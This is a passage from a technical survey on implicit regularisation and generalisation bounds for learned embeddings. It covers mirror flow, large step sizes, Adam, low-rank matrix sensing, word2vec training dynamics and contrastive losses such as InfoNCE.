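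### Copies of a unit

Whether training tends to reduce the number of long columns depends partly on whether it matters that several columns do the same job. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, answer this precisely for two-layer ReLU classifiers. Mirror flow is a version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the gradient changes a transformed copy of the weights. A function called the potential determines the transformation. When the potential is half the sum of squared weights, mirror flow is ordinary gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

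Let the strength cⱼ of unit j be the size of its output weight times the norm of its input weights (the kind of norm depends on the potential). Late in training, the direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for making

Σⱼ cⱼ^p

as small as possible while the network still classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin. The exponent p is 1/2 for the hyperbolic entropy, the potential that corresponds to the diagonal network, and 1 for ordinary gradient descent. A potential built on cubes of the weights gives 3/2. Now replace one unit of strength 1 with four identical units of strength ¼, which leaves the network's function unchanged:

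| Potential | Exponent p | One unit | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic entropy | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Squares (gradient descent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubes | 3/2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hyperbolic entropy favours merging copies of a unit, and the cubic potential favours splitting a unit into copies. Ordinary gradient descent is the boundary case and favours neither. It can favour having few distinct kinds of unit, but the number of copies of each kind depends on the initialisation.

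The squared lengths of the columns in a linear embedding work the same way, as in the earlier example of four identical columns. This is consistent with the dense columns on the digits, but the theorem does not cover them. Jacobs and Montúfar assume a loss that never reaches zero, so the weights grow forever, whereas Kozdoba and Mannor's loss stops pushing a different-class pair apart once the distance between them reaches a threshold.

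Jacobs and Montúfar trained networks with 100 hidden units to imitate one with three. The hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights in a few units, the cubic potential left many more active, and gradient descent left many units with small, scattered weights. When they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the hyperbolic entropy gave the best validation accuracy, and the resulting network lost the least accuracy when they removed small weights. But the theoretical preference can take exponentially long to appear unless a smoothing constant in the potential is very small.

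Another way to get the same bias is to write every weight as a product m · w and train both factors. Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* that weights trained this way can get stuck at zero. In a simplified version of the update, a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 · exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.041, then 0.034, and so on, but never changes sign. An ordinary gradient step takes it straight to −0.05. Their method alternates the two kinds of step, which keeps a milder preference for sparsity and lets weights cross zero. They report better accuracy on image benchmarks, even for networks they did not make sparse.

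### Large steps and noise

The results so far mostly assume small steps. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, found that large steps can make networks sparser even with no penalty on the weights. With large steps, the training loss falls and then levels off on average, because the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. While the loss stays high, the random choice of training examples keeps adding noise to the updates, and in a diagonal linear network the noise on a weight is proportional to its partner weight.

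Noise of this kind shrinks weights. If each step multiplies a weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the expected value doesn't change, but one step up and one step down multiply the weight by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps a typical weight is below 1% of its starting size. The gradient restores the weights needed to fit the data, and the others decay. Earlier work proved this for a similar noisy process in diagonal networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that it also happens in other networks.

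One test of this idea used a diagonal network with 80 examples and 200 features, of which 20 mattered. Keeping the step size large for longer before reducing it gave sparser coefficients and lower test loss. Noise was essential, since gradient descent on the full training set did not in general find the sparsest solution, even with large steps.

They also trained DenseNet-100, a deep image network, with batches of 256 images. They measured sparsity as the share of a layer's outputs that are nonzero for a given image, counting a group of strongly correlated outputs as one. Near the end of the network, this share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. In their basic setting on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. They leave open whether the sparser features cause the lower error.

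This sparsity is in the outputs, not the columns. In a small network with rectified linear units, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the simplification came from zero outputs rather than zero weights, so the result doesn't contradict the dense columns on the digits. In a linear embedding, the noise enters through the matrix G, which is the same for every column. The noise can therefore shrink whole directions of the input space, but it cannot remove individual columns.

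Large steps without noise can make the solution either sparser or denser. In *Mind the Drift*, Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) studied a diagonal network with three coefficients and two training examples. The examples had features (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and both had a target of 3.1. The sparse solution is (0, 0, 3.1) and the dense one is about (2.19, 2.19, 0). With a step size of 0.3, training ended closer to the sparse solution. With 0.4, it oscillated and put more weight on the first two coefficients.

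Part of the reason is that gradient descent can settle only where the curvature of the loss is below 2 divided by the step size. The calculated minimum curvature is 6.2 at the sparse solution and 4.4 at the dense one. A step size of 0.3 allows curvature up to 6.7, so both solutions are possible, but a step size of 0.4 allows only 5, which rules out the sparse one.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the path to these solutions with two corrections to the theory for small steps. The first, which they call the Gain, acts like a smaller initial weight and is strongest for the coefficients with the largest gradients. A smaller initial weight increases the penalty in Q on a nonzero coefficient. The sparse solution in the example uses the coefficient with the largest gradient, so the Gain favours the dense solution. The second correction, the Drift, pushes coefficients in a particular direction and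 offsets much of the Gain in the example. The Drift builds up while the gradients keep their sign and largely cancels once training oscillates, whereas the Gain keeps growing. With a modified update that shifts the Gain onto coefficients with small gradients, they recovered four nonzero coefficients among 768 from 48 examples much more accurately than with ordinary gradient descent, with or without random batches.

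### Adam compared with gradient descent

Adam's effect depends on which kind of sparsity you measure. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) analyses diagonal networks trained on labels with random noise. In these networks, stochastic gradient descent acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and Adam acts like a penalty on the sum of their square roots. In the example above, the first penalty is 1.2 for the solution (0.4, 0.8) and 1 for (0, 1), while the second is about 1.53 for (0.4, 0.8) and 1 for (0, 1). Adam should therefore favour the sparse solution more strongly than stochastic gradient descent does.

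Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam learns more varied features than gradient descent in a network with 100 hidden units. Their data had one negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one above the other. They proved that gradient descent with very small steps turns every unit to point left or right, which gives a straight boundary between the classes. A simplified Adam, which has no momentum and uses only the signs of the gradients, ends with units pointing in three directions and a bent boundary. Under some conditions on the clusters, the bent boundary has a lower test error.

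In that setting, neither optimiser reduces the number of units in use. Gradient descent makes many units point the same way, similar to the overlapping columns of the digit embeddings, while the simplified Adam spreads its units over more directions. The proofs use fixed output weights, unlimited data and a loss that is linear in the network's output, so they do not carry over directly to an embedding loss with thresholds. They do suggest that training the digit embeddings with Adam might give a smaller spectral norm relative to the column lengths.

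### Cases where sparse features generalise worse

Sparser features are not always better. Petrini and colleagues compared networks that learn sparse features with networks in the lazy regime, where the initial weights are so large that training barely changes the features. A large α puts the diagonal network in the same regime.

They first tested regression on random functions defined on a sphere in d dimensions, using a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. To obtain sparse features, they added a small L1 penalty on the output weights. Starting from very small weights without a penalty also gave sparse solutions, in which the number of distinct active units was at most proportional to the number of training examples n. For the lazy regime, they computed the infinitely wide limit exactly.

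They predicted how fast the test error falls with n. For a constant function, the error falls like n^(−β), with these exponents:

| Dimension d | β, sparse features | β, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

In five dimensions, ten times as much data should divide the error by about 56 with sparse features and by about 316 with lazy training. This prediction comes from a scaling argument, not a full proof. Simulations agreed with the predictions, apart from a gap in two dimensions that closed with longer training.

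A network with a smooth spread of units can represent a constant function better than one with few distinct units, because its output is smoother. Each rectified linear unit bends the function along one boundary, so a network with few distinct units has few places to bend and leaves sharp kinks. The two kinds of network do equally well on rough target functions. Earlier work shows that sparse features work better when the target depends on only a few directions of the input.

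The second test used the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Petrini and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 1,000 hidden units and averaged the results over several random starts. The lazy method had the lower test error on all three datasets. They also measured how much each network's output changed when they slightly deformed an image, by about one pixel on average, relative to the change caused by random noise of the same size. The lazy networks were less sensitive to the deformations. Since a small deformation rarely changes what an image shows, they consider this lower sensitivity a plausible cause of the difference in error.

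These networks were classifiers, so extending the result to embeddings of the digits is an inference. If it holds, forcing the digit embeddings to use few distinct directions could raise their loss on new images even though it would improve the sparse bound. The result is specific to fully connected networks. Learning features usually helps modern image architectures, and Petrini and colleagues say there is still no sufficient explanation for this.

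## Linear embeddings: low rank in place of sparsity

With φ(x) = x, an embedding can have sparse columns or dense columns and compute exactly the same distances. Its distance function is

ρ(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′), where M = AAᵀ/k

so the weights matter only through the d × d matrix M, and many different matrices A give the same M.

### Rotating the outputs

The k outputs of an embedding are the coordinates of a point. Turning all the points together about the origin leaves the distances between them unchanged. In terms of the weights, this replaces A with AQ, where Q is a k × k rotation matrix. M stays the same, because QQᵀ is the identity and so (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AAᵀ, but the columns change. If A has columns (3, 0) and (0, 1), a turn of 45° gives the columns (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71):

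| | A | A after a 45° turn |
|---|---|---|
| Column lengths | 3 and 1 | 2.24 and 2.24 |
| (2,1)-norm | 4 | 4.47 |
| (2,∞)-norm | 3 | 2.24 |
| Spectral norm | 3 | 3 |

For any A, some rotation makes the columns perpendicular. This gives the smallest (2,1)-norm that any rotation can achieve and leaves only as many nonzero columns as the rank of A, which is the number of independent input directions that affect the distance. Another rotation makes all k columns equally long. A low-rank embedding can therefore be sparse or dense depending on the rotation, so the learned distance determines its rank but not its sparsity.

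Rotation also gives a shorter explanation of why gradient descent leaves linear embeddings dense. Rotating A to AQ does not change the loss, and a gradient step from AQ leads to the rotated result of a step from A. If the initial weights are independent and normal, A and AQ are also equally likely starting points. The trained weights are therefore equally likely to have any orientation, and almost every orientation of a low-rank matrix has k nonzero columns. A (2,1) penalty removes this symmetry because its value depends on the orientation.

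Increasing the width of a linear embedding beyond k = d also adds no new distance functions, because M can already be any positive semidefinite matrix (a symmetric matrix that never gives a negative distance). A linear embedding of the digits with 5,000 outputs has 3.9 million weights, but it can produce only the distance functions that 784 outputs can produce, each described by 307,720 numbers. Any uniform bound on the distances at 784 outputs therefore holds at 5,000 too. Sigmoid embeddings have no such limit, because rotating the weighted sums before applying φ changes the distances.

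### A bound that depends only on M

Verma and Branson proved a bound for linear embeddings that no rotation affects. In the notation used here, Kozdoba and Mannor write it as

ℜₙ(F) ≤ b² · ‖AAᵀ‖_F / (k√n)

up to a constant, where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm.

To prove the bound, let zᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ′ be the difference within pair i. As with the linear metrics of Cao and colleagues, the score against random signs is the sum of the products of matching entries of M and G = Σᵢ εᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this score is at most ‖M‖_F · ‖G‖_F. When we average ‖G‖_F² over the signs, the products of different pairs cancel, leaving the sum of ‖zᵢ‖⁴. Each difference has length at most 2b, so ‖G‖_F is at most 4b²√n on average. Dividing by n gives the bound, with a constant of 4. The proof does not involve columns, but like that of Cao and colleagues it works only for φ(x) = x.

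The earlier example of one column of length 10 against 100 identical columns of length 1 separated the sparse bound from the bounded-column bound. Both matrices have AAᵀ = 100uuᵀ, so the new factor ‖AAᵀ‖_F/k is 1 for both. Up to constants, the two other bounds follow from this one through standard inequalities:

- ‖AAᵀ‖_F is at most the spectral norm of A times its Frobenius norm, and so at most the spectral norm times the (2,1)-norm.
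- ‖AAᵀ‖_F is at most the sum of the squared column lengths, and so at most k times the squared length of the longest column.

It also improves on the mean squared column length, q, which gave a single bound for both regimes. The eigenvalues of M are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. Their sum is q, whereas ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. With ten eigenvalues equal to 1, q is 10 and ‖M‖_F is about 3.2.

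### How the dimension returns

The bound contains neither d nor k, yet Verma and Branson also proved that the number of training examples must grow with d if one assumes nothing about the data. The norm of an ordinary distance shows why the two results are consistent. Setting k = d and A = √d times the identity matrix gives the squared Euclidean distance between the raw inputs. Dividing by k cancels the factor of d in AᵀA, so M is the identity.

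Each column of this A has length √d, so the bounded-column bound is d · b²/√n. Verma and Branson's is √d · b²/√n, because the identity matrix has Frobenius norm √d. The dimension enters their bound only through the norm. Their upper bound for the general case has this form. They fix the scale by setting the largest eigenvalue of M to 1, so ‖M‖_F is at most √d, and the generalisation gap is at most of order λb²√(d/n).

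The lower bound applies to any algorithm that minimises the training loss. For any ε below 1/64, there are data on which the algorithm, given at most (d + 1)/(512ε²) pairs, has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of ending with an expected loss more than ε above the best possible. With ε = 0.01, this limit is about 15,000 pairs for d = 784 and 293,000 for d = 15,000.

The longer version of Verma and Branson's paper gives the construction. The inputs are the d + 1 corners of a regular simplex, the d-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, so they are all equally far apart. Each corner has label 1 with probability (1 + √α)/2 or (1 − √α)/2, and the algorithm must work out which. Two corners share a label with probability (1 + α)/2 if they have the same probability of label 1, and (1 − α)/2 if they don't. For α = 0.1, the algorithm must distinguish 55% from 45%, which takes on the order of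 a hundred pairs per corner. Learning about one corner does not help with the others, so the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to d.

The best metric M in this construction has rank one, because a single column can send the corners that lean towards label 1 to one point and the rest to another. The difficulty comes from the scale of M, not its rank. With the largest eigenvalue fixed at 1, the two points can be as little as 4/d apart in squared distance, so the proof sets the threshold at 4/d and the slope of the loss at d/4. Keeping the threshold at 1 would require a column of length √d/2. Low rank without a cap on the norm therefore gives no dimension-free guarantee.

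Verma and Branson's refined bound replaces d with ‖M‖_F², the sum of the squared eigenvalues, when the largest eigenvalue is fixed at 1. They call its value for the best metric the intrinsic complexity of a dataset. This value is never more than the rank and can be much less. For example, a metric with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1 has rank 3 but a value of 1.26, however many input features there are. Since nobody knows the intrinsic complexity in advance, they state the bound for all values at once, with slightly lower confidence. They recommend adding a multiple of ‖M‖_F² to the training loss.

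The number of examples needed depends more strongly on the dimension d if one trains the metric to help a particular kind of classifier instead of to satisfy distance thresholds. The upper and lower bounds then both grow like d², up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the classifier itself.

### Experiments with noise features

Verma and Branson tested the effect of useless features on three small datasets: Iris (150 examples, 4 features), Wine (178 examples, 13 features) and Ionosphere (351 examples, 34 features). They added up to 500 features of correlated random noise and trained two standard algorithms, Large Margin Nearest Neighbor (LMNN) and Information-Theoretic Metric Learning (ITML), on 70% of the examples. They gave each new example the majority label of its three nearest neighbours under the learned distance and averaged the results over 20 runs.

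Without regularisation, both algorithms got worse quickly as noise features were added, until they were no better than nearest neighbours with the raw Euclidean distance. With regularisation, both did much better, and ITML's error hardly rose even at the highest noise levels.

As generated, each noise feature has a variance about equal to the number of noise features, so adding more of them also increased the variance of each one, which made the test harsher. The test was easier for the regularised ITML because it started from a metric that used only the single most discriminating feature, and so already had information about which feature was useful. The LMNN result is cleaner evidence for a norm penalty, because it used the penalty on ‖M‖_F² with a strength chosen on separate validation data.

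These results are consistent with the flat gap on the digits. Adding inputs can cause overfitting even when adding outputs does not. With 150 noise features added, Iris has more features than training examples (105), whereas the digits have far fewer pixels than images.

### Learning one direction at a time

Verma and Branson limited the norm with a penalty. Gradient descent on A might make M simple without one. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely in matrix sensing, where the aim is to recover an unknown positive semidefinite matrix M* of rank r from n measurements. Each measurement is the sum of the products of matching entries of M* and a known matrix. A linear embedding has the same structure, since the distance between two inputs is such a measurement of M, with zzᵀ as the known matrix.

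Li, Ma and Zhang (2019), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, wrote the unknown rank-r matrix M* as UUᵀ with a full d × d matrix U and ran gradient descent on the squared error. The training data do not determine M*, because U has d² weights and there are only about d · r² measurements, up to logarithms. For d = 784 and r = 3, that is about 7,000 measurements for 307,720 unknown numbers. They proved that gradient descent still recovers M* if it starts from a small multiple of a rotation matrix. The final error shrinks with the size of the starting weights, not with their number. Starting weights of size 1/d⁵ make the error negligible, whereas diagonal networks can require exponentially small ones.

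To see the mechanism, suppose there are so many measurements that the training loss equals the expected loss. Gradient descent then treats each eigendirection of M* separately. Let p be the size of UUᵀ in one direction and p* the corresponding eigenvalue of M*. With small steps and a suitable unit of time,

dp/dt = p · (p* − p)

While p is small, it grows exponentially at rate p*, and it levels off when it reaches p*. Take two directions with p* = 1 and p* = 0.25, both starting at 0.0001:

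| Time | p, target 1 | p, target 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.0012 |
| 15 | 0.997 | 0.0042 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.225 |

At time 15 the matrix is almost exactly rank one, although nothing in the loss favours low rank. The effect depends on the starting values. When the larger direction reaches 90% of its target, the smaller one is at 0.7% of its own target if both started at 0.0001, but at 67% if both started at 0.1.

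With limited data, sampling error creates false targets in directions where M* is zero. A direction with a false target of 0.05 gets halfway there at about time 124, while the direction with target 0.25 gets halfway at time 31. So for a long period the real directions are fully learned and the false ones are still tiny. Li and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the unwanted part of U grows exponentially but more slowly than the wanted part. Throughout this period U stays close to a low-rank matrix, and for low-rank matrices the training loss and the expected loss are nearly equal. Their argument thus resembles a uniform bound that covers only the matrices reached during training.

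Writing the matrix as a product is essential. If gradient descent adjusts the d × d matrix itself, every direction approaches its target at the same rate, so the model learns the false directions as quickly as the real ones. Li and colleagues note that gradient descent then finds a solution that fits the data but does not generalise.

### Why the theorem does not cover pair differences

The recovery theorem assumes restricted isometry, which means that the measurements approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Specifically, for some small δ, the average squared measurement of every low-rank matrix X lies between (1 − δ)‖X‖_F² and (1 + δ)‖X‖_F². Random measurement matrices with independent normal entries satisfy this condition if there are enough of them.

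Pair differences do not satisfy restricted isometry. Li and colleagues point out that measurement matrices of the form zzᵀ fail even if z is a vector of independent normal numbers. Let z₁ be the first pair's difference, and let X be the rank-one matrix of Frobenius norm 1 that points along it. The first measurement of X is ‖z₁‖², which is about d, so this pair alone contributes about d²/n to the average of the squared measurements. With d = 784 and 7,000 pairs, that average is at least about 88, whereas restricted isometry requires about 1.

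Li and colleagues get around this by changing the algorithm. They consider a network that adds up the squares of its hidden units, which is a linear embedding applied to z, apart from the division by k. For normally distributed inputs, a modified gradient descent recovers the network from about d · r⁵ examples, times a power of the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues. The work on matrix sensing offers a mechanism for embeddings but no guarantee, because differences between images are far from normally distributed, and an embedding loss supplies only a threshold that each pair's distance should stay below or exceed, not the correct distance.

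Noise can also destroy the effect. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, tried to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 using gradient descent that adds random noise to the weights whenever the gradient is small. Such noise is a common way to escape saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. When the weight matrix had three columns, the method quickly converged to the right answer. When it had four, one more than necessary, the method settled on a matrix of rank above 3 with a large error, because the noise pushed the weights in every direction, including directions in which they should have stayed near zero.

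Ma and colleagues proved that the noise can be far smaller, because the number of steps needed to leave a saddle point grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the size of the noise. In their simulations γ = 10⁻¹⁵ was enough, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Noise from random batches is less harmful than noise added directly to the weights. In a linear embedding, each batch update multiplies all the columns by one matrix, so it can tilt the learned directions but cannot raise the rank of A.

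### Word embeddings

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the same one-at-a-time learning in word2vec, an embedding algorithm used in practice. Word2vec gives each word a vector, raises the inner products of words that occur near each other in text, and lowers those of randomly paired words. It is a linear embedding whose input has one feature per vocabulary word, and its loss uses similarities instead of distances.

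Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec loss with its fourth-order approximation around zero weights and chose the weighting of word pairs so that every pair counts equally. The loss then becomes, up to constants, the squared error between WWᵀ and a fixed matrix, where W holds one word vector per row. The entry of that matrix for words i and j is

(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which the two words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is the frequency expected by chance. The target is 0.67 for a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance, and −2 for a pair that never occurs together. The target for the exact word2vec loss is instead the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), which is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together.

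From a very small start, each eigendirection of the target follows the same curve as in the two-direction example, with a waiting time of (1/p*) · ln(p*/p₀), where p₀ is the starting size. The loss falls in steps, and the rank of the embedding rises by one at each step. Stopping early therefore limits the rank, not the size of the weights. This result is proved for weights that start aligned with the target. For random starts, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that they expect can be made rigorous.

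The approximation was tested on two billion tokens (words or word-like units) of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 outputs. On a standard set of analogies, such as man is to woman as king is to queen, word2vec scored 68.0% and the approximation 65.1%. Factorising the target matrix directly, without gradient descent, scored 66.3%. Factorising the logarithmic target scored 8.4%, or 50.6% with its negative entries set to zero. The first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The theory predicted the timing well even though the experiments used random batches and starting values that were not small.

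Direct factorisation does as well as training, which suggests that the order of learning matters little for the final result here. With 200 outputs and 10,000 words, the width alone limits the rank to 200, and gradient descent ends near the best matrix of that rank. The order matters if training stops early, or if the embedding is wide enough to learn directions that don't help. Karkada and colleagues found some evidence that such directions exist. For instance, the difference between the vectors of a verb's two forms lies mostly in a few of the top directions. As the embedding learned more directions, the share of that difference common to all such verbs first rose and then fell. Accuracy on the analogies did not always fall with it, because the word vectors also moved further apart. These results do not measure a generalisation gap.

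The clear steps depend on weighting all pairs equally. With general weights, Karkada and colleagues cannot describe the training path, and *word2vec* shows some mixing between directions. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) simulates a simplified language model in which weighting the squared loss makes gradient descent learn all directions at once. Embedding losses also weight pairs unequally, since a different-class pair stops contributing once it passes its threshold, so one should not expect clear steps from them.

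### When only one matrix fits the data

In a rival explanation, gradient descent has no special role. A matrix of the form AAᵀ is always positive semidefinite, and this restriction alone can determine the solution.

Restricting a matrix to be positive semidefinite can determine entries that the measurements alone do not. Let M be a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries m₁ and m₂ and off-diagonal entry c. Measuring it along (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives m₁ and m₂ but doesn't constrain c in general. A positive semidefinite matrix, however, satisfies c² ≤ m₁m₂. If the measurements are 1 and 0, c must therefore be 0, and any algorithm that fits the data under this restriction finds the same rank-one matrix. If the measurements are 1 and 1, any c between −1 and 1 fits. The true matrix may have rank one, with c = 1, but gradient descent from a small multiple of the identity leaves c at 0 and ends at the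 identity, which has rank two. In that case neither the restriction nor gradient descent recovers the true matrix.

Slawski, Li and Hein (2015), in *Regularization-free estimation in trace regression with symmetric positive semidefinite matrices*, studied when the restriction is enough. They compared plain least squares over positive semidefinite matrices with methods that add a nuclear-norm penalty. In simulations with noisy measurements of 50 × 50 matrices of rank 1 to 10, plain least squares was about as accurate as the penalised methods, even though their penalties were carefully tuned, but it needed slightly more measurements at the higher ranks. The measurement matrices had the form zzᵀ with normally distributed z. In further simulations, the number of measurements required grew in proportion to d · r.

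Whether positive semidefiniteness is enough to recover the matrix depends on the form of the measurements. For symmetric measurement matrices with normally distributed entries, Slawski and colleagues showed that requiring the solution to be positive semidefinite does not help below about d(d + 1)/4 measurements, because some nonzero positive semidefinite matrix then gives zero on all of them. For d = 784 the limit is about 154,000. Li and colleagues recover a matrix of rank 3 from about 7,000 measurements of nearly this kind, so positive semidefiniteness cannot explain their result and the bias of gradient descent must. This is consistent with their simulations, in which gradient descent on the full matrix, with a projection to keep it positive semidefinite, generalised less well than gradient descent on U.

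Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev (2018), in *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing*, explain why positive semidefinite measurement matrices are different. Suppose some weighted sum of them, B, is positive definite. Every M that fits the data then gives the same value when measured with B, namely the same weighted sum of the data. After a change of coordinates that turns B into the identity, this value is the sum of the eigenvalues of M, which is the nuclear norm when M is positive semidefinite. All the positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data therefore have the same nuclear norm in these coordinates, so if the low-rank one is the only minimiser, it is the only one that fits.

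They prove that the conditions hold for random measurement matrices of full rank, without noise. The measurement matrices formed from pair differences have rank one, which is closer to one of their experiments. In that experiment, with 15 × 15 matrices, least squares over positive semidefinite matrices came close to the true matrix with far fewer than the 120 measurements that an unrestricted fit needs. They also reconstructed simulated quantum states from 1,536 measurements of a matrix with 16,384 entries. Minimising the nuclear norm, minimising the Frobenius norm and requiring only that the matrix be positive semidefinite all gave results within 0.001 of the true matrix, although only the nuclear norm favours low rank. Gradient descent on a full-size U was slower and stopped at a distance of 0.014 from the true matrix.

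### Which explanation fits embeddings

Pair differences give measurements of the form zzᵀ, the case where positive semidefiniteness restricts the solution most. The restriction is even stronger when the target distance is zero. If zᵀMz = 0 and M is positive semidefinite, then Mz = 0, so a same-class pair at distance zero fixes d numbers instead of one.

The newsgroup data have about 7,700 training emails in ten groups. If no email is a linear combination of the others, differences between emails in the same group span about 7,690 directions, and differences between groups add nine more. A linear embedding that put every same-group training pair at distance zero would have to map those 7,690 directions to zero, so it would have rank at most nine on the differences between training emails, whichever algorithm found it. Low rank on the training data therefore follows from fitting them, and it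 does not remove the leftover weights that add noise to the distances of new emails.

The digits leave less freedom in the choice of embedding. There are far more images than pixels, so differences between same-class images cover nearly every direction in which the images vary. No useful embedding can therefore put all same-class pairs at distance zero, and training has to compromise. Kozdoba and Mannor's training loss on the digits, with no cap and a same-class threshold of zero, is a convex function of M when φ(x) = x, so all its minima have the same loss. If the minimum is unique, as one would expect with so many pairs, every method that reaches it learns the same distances.

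That loss also contains a term close to a nuclear-norm penalty. Each same-class pair contributes a multiple of zᵀMz. In coordinates aligned with the main directions in which same-class pairs differ, the sum over these pairs is a weighted sum of the diagonal entries of M. If all the weights were equal, this sum would be a multiple of the nuclear norm of M, which equals the mean squared column length of A.

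A small example shows how this produces low rank. Suppose same-class pairs have average squared differences of 1 and 0.5 in two directions, different-class pairs always have squared differences of 4 and 1, and M is diagonal with entries m₁ and m₂. The different-class pairs reach the threshold of 0.5 when 4m₁ + m₂ = 0.5, and the same-class pairs have an average distance of m₁ + 0.5m₂. That average is 0.125 if M uses only the first direction and 0.25 if it uses only the second, so the minimum has rank one. Real data have many kinds of different-class pairs and need more directions, but the minimum includes a new direction only if it lowers the average same-class distance.

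For linear embeddings of the digits, the loss can therefore explain why M is simple and why the columns have bounded length, without relying on a penalty or on the order in which gradient descent learns. The loss still leaves the columns dense, because the sum of the eigenvalues does not depend on the rotation. This fits the measurements on the digits, where the columns were dense and overlapped heavily in one direction.

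The argument does not carry over to the sigmoid. Same-class pairs pull a sigmoid's outputs together, but a long column can satisfy them without shrinking if both its weighted sums fall where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

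## Deep encoders and contrastive losses

Most embeddings in use come from deep encoders, and their training usually compares each input with many others at once. Both the depth and the comparisons can weaken a generalisation guarantee. The bound could grow with the number of inputs compared, and for a deep network it also depends on the norms of every layer.

### One positive against many negatives

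The pair loss of the earlier sections takes two inputs and a label. A contrastive loss takes a tuple: an anchor x, one positive x⁺ that should be similar to it, and N negatives x₁⁻, …, x_N⁻ that should not. The most common one is InfoNCE. The encoder scales every output vector to length 1, so the similarity f(x)·f(x′) is the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1. The loss is

log( 1 + Σᵢ exp( (f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻) − f(x)·f(x⁺)) / τ ) )

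where the sum runs over the negatives and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The pair loss has fixed thresholds S and D, while InfoNCE depends only on how much more similar the anchor is to the positive than to each negative.

Suppose that the positive has similarity 0.8 to the anchor and that there are two negatives:

| Temperature τ | Loss with negatives at 0.3 and 0.1 | Loss with negatives at 0.9 and 0.1 |
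|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 1.31 |

At a low temperature τ, a correctly ordered tuple has a loss near zero, and a single negative that is too close makes the loss large. If no similarity difference changes by more than h, the loss changes by at most h/τ, so 1/τ corresponds to the slope λ in the pair loss. An encoder that maps every input to the same point has a loss of log(1 + N) at every temperature, where N is the number of negatives.

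### Unit length or division by k

Scaling embeddings to unit length keeps distances on the same scale at every width, as dividing by k does. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so it lies between 0 and 4 for any number of outputs. Duplicating every output leaves distances unchanged under either method.

Division by k leaves the scale of the weights in the distances, so a cap on column length limits what the embedding can do. Unit-length scaling removes that scale. With φ(x) = x, for example, multiplying A by 10 makes every output vector ten times longer, and the scaling undoes this. With a single output, the scaled value is the sign of w·x, +1 or −1, however short the column w is. The complexity of such yes-or-no functions is of order √(d/n), as for very long sigmoid columns, so the bound again depends on the number of input features, d.

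With more outputs, scaling causes a problem when the unscaled vector is short. Moving a vector of length 1 by 0.01 turns it by at most about 0.01 radians, but the same movement can turn a vector of length 0.1 by 0.1 radians. A bound that tracks how small changes in the weights affect the scaled outputs therefore needs a lower limit on the length of the unscaled outputs as well as a cap on the columns. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by shortening only output vectors longer than some limit c, which never moves two outputs further apart.

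### How the number of negatives drops out

Arora and colleagues started this line of work in 2019. In their framework, the training set contains n independent tuples, each with N + 2 fresh inputs. The anchor and the positive are drawn independently from one hidden class, and the N negatives are drawn at random from the data as a whole. According to Lei and colleagues, the bound Arora and colleagues give on the generalisation gap for InfoNCE without a temperature is of order N√k/√n.

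The bound requires far too many training tuples for practical settings. With N negatives and k outputs, the number of tuples must exceed N²k. One image system used 65,536 negatives, which with 128 outputs would require about 550 billion tuples. Many experiments have also found that more negatives help, so the factor N in the bound is probably an artefact of the proof.

The loss takes N scores, f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻), one for each negative. Arora and colleagues measured a change in these scores by its Euclidean length. If every score changes by h, that length is h√N, but the loss changes by at most h. This accounts for one factor of √N. The other comes from replacing the spectral norm of a matrix of derivatives with its Frobenius norm, which can be √N times larger.

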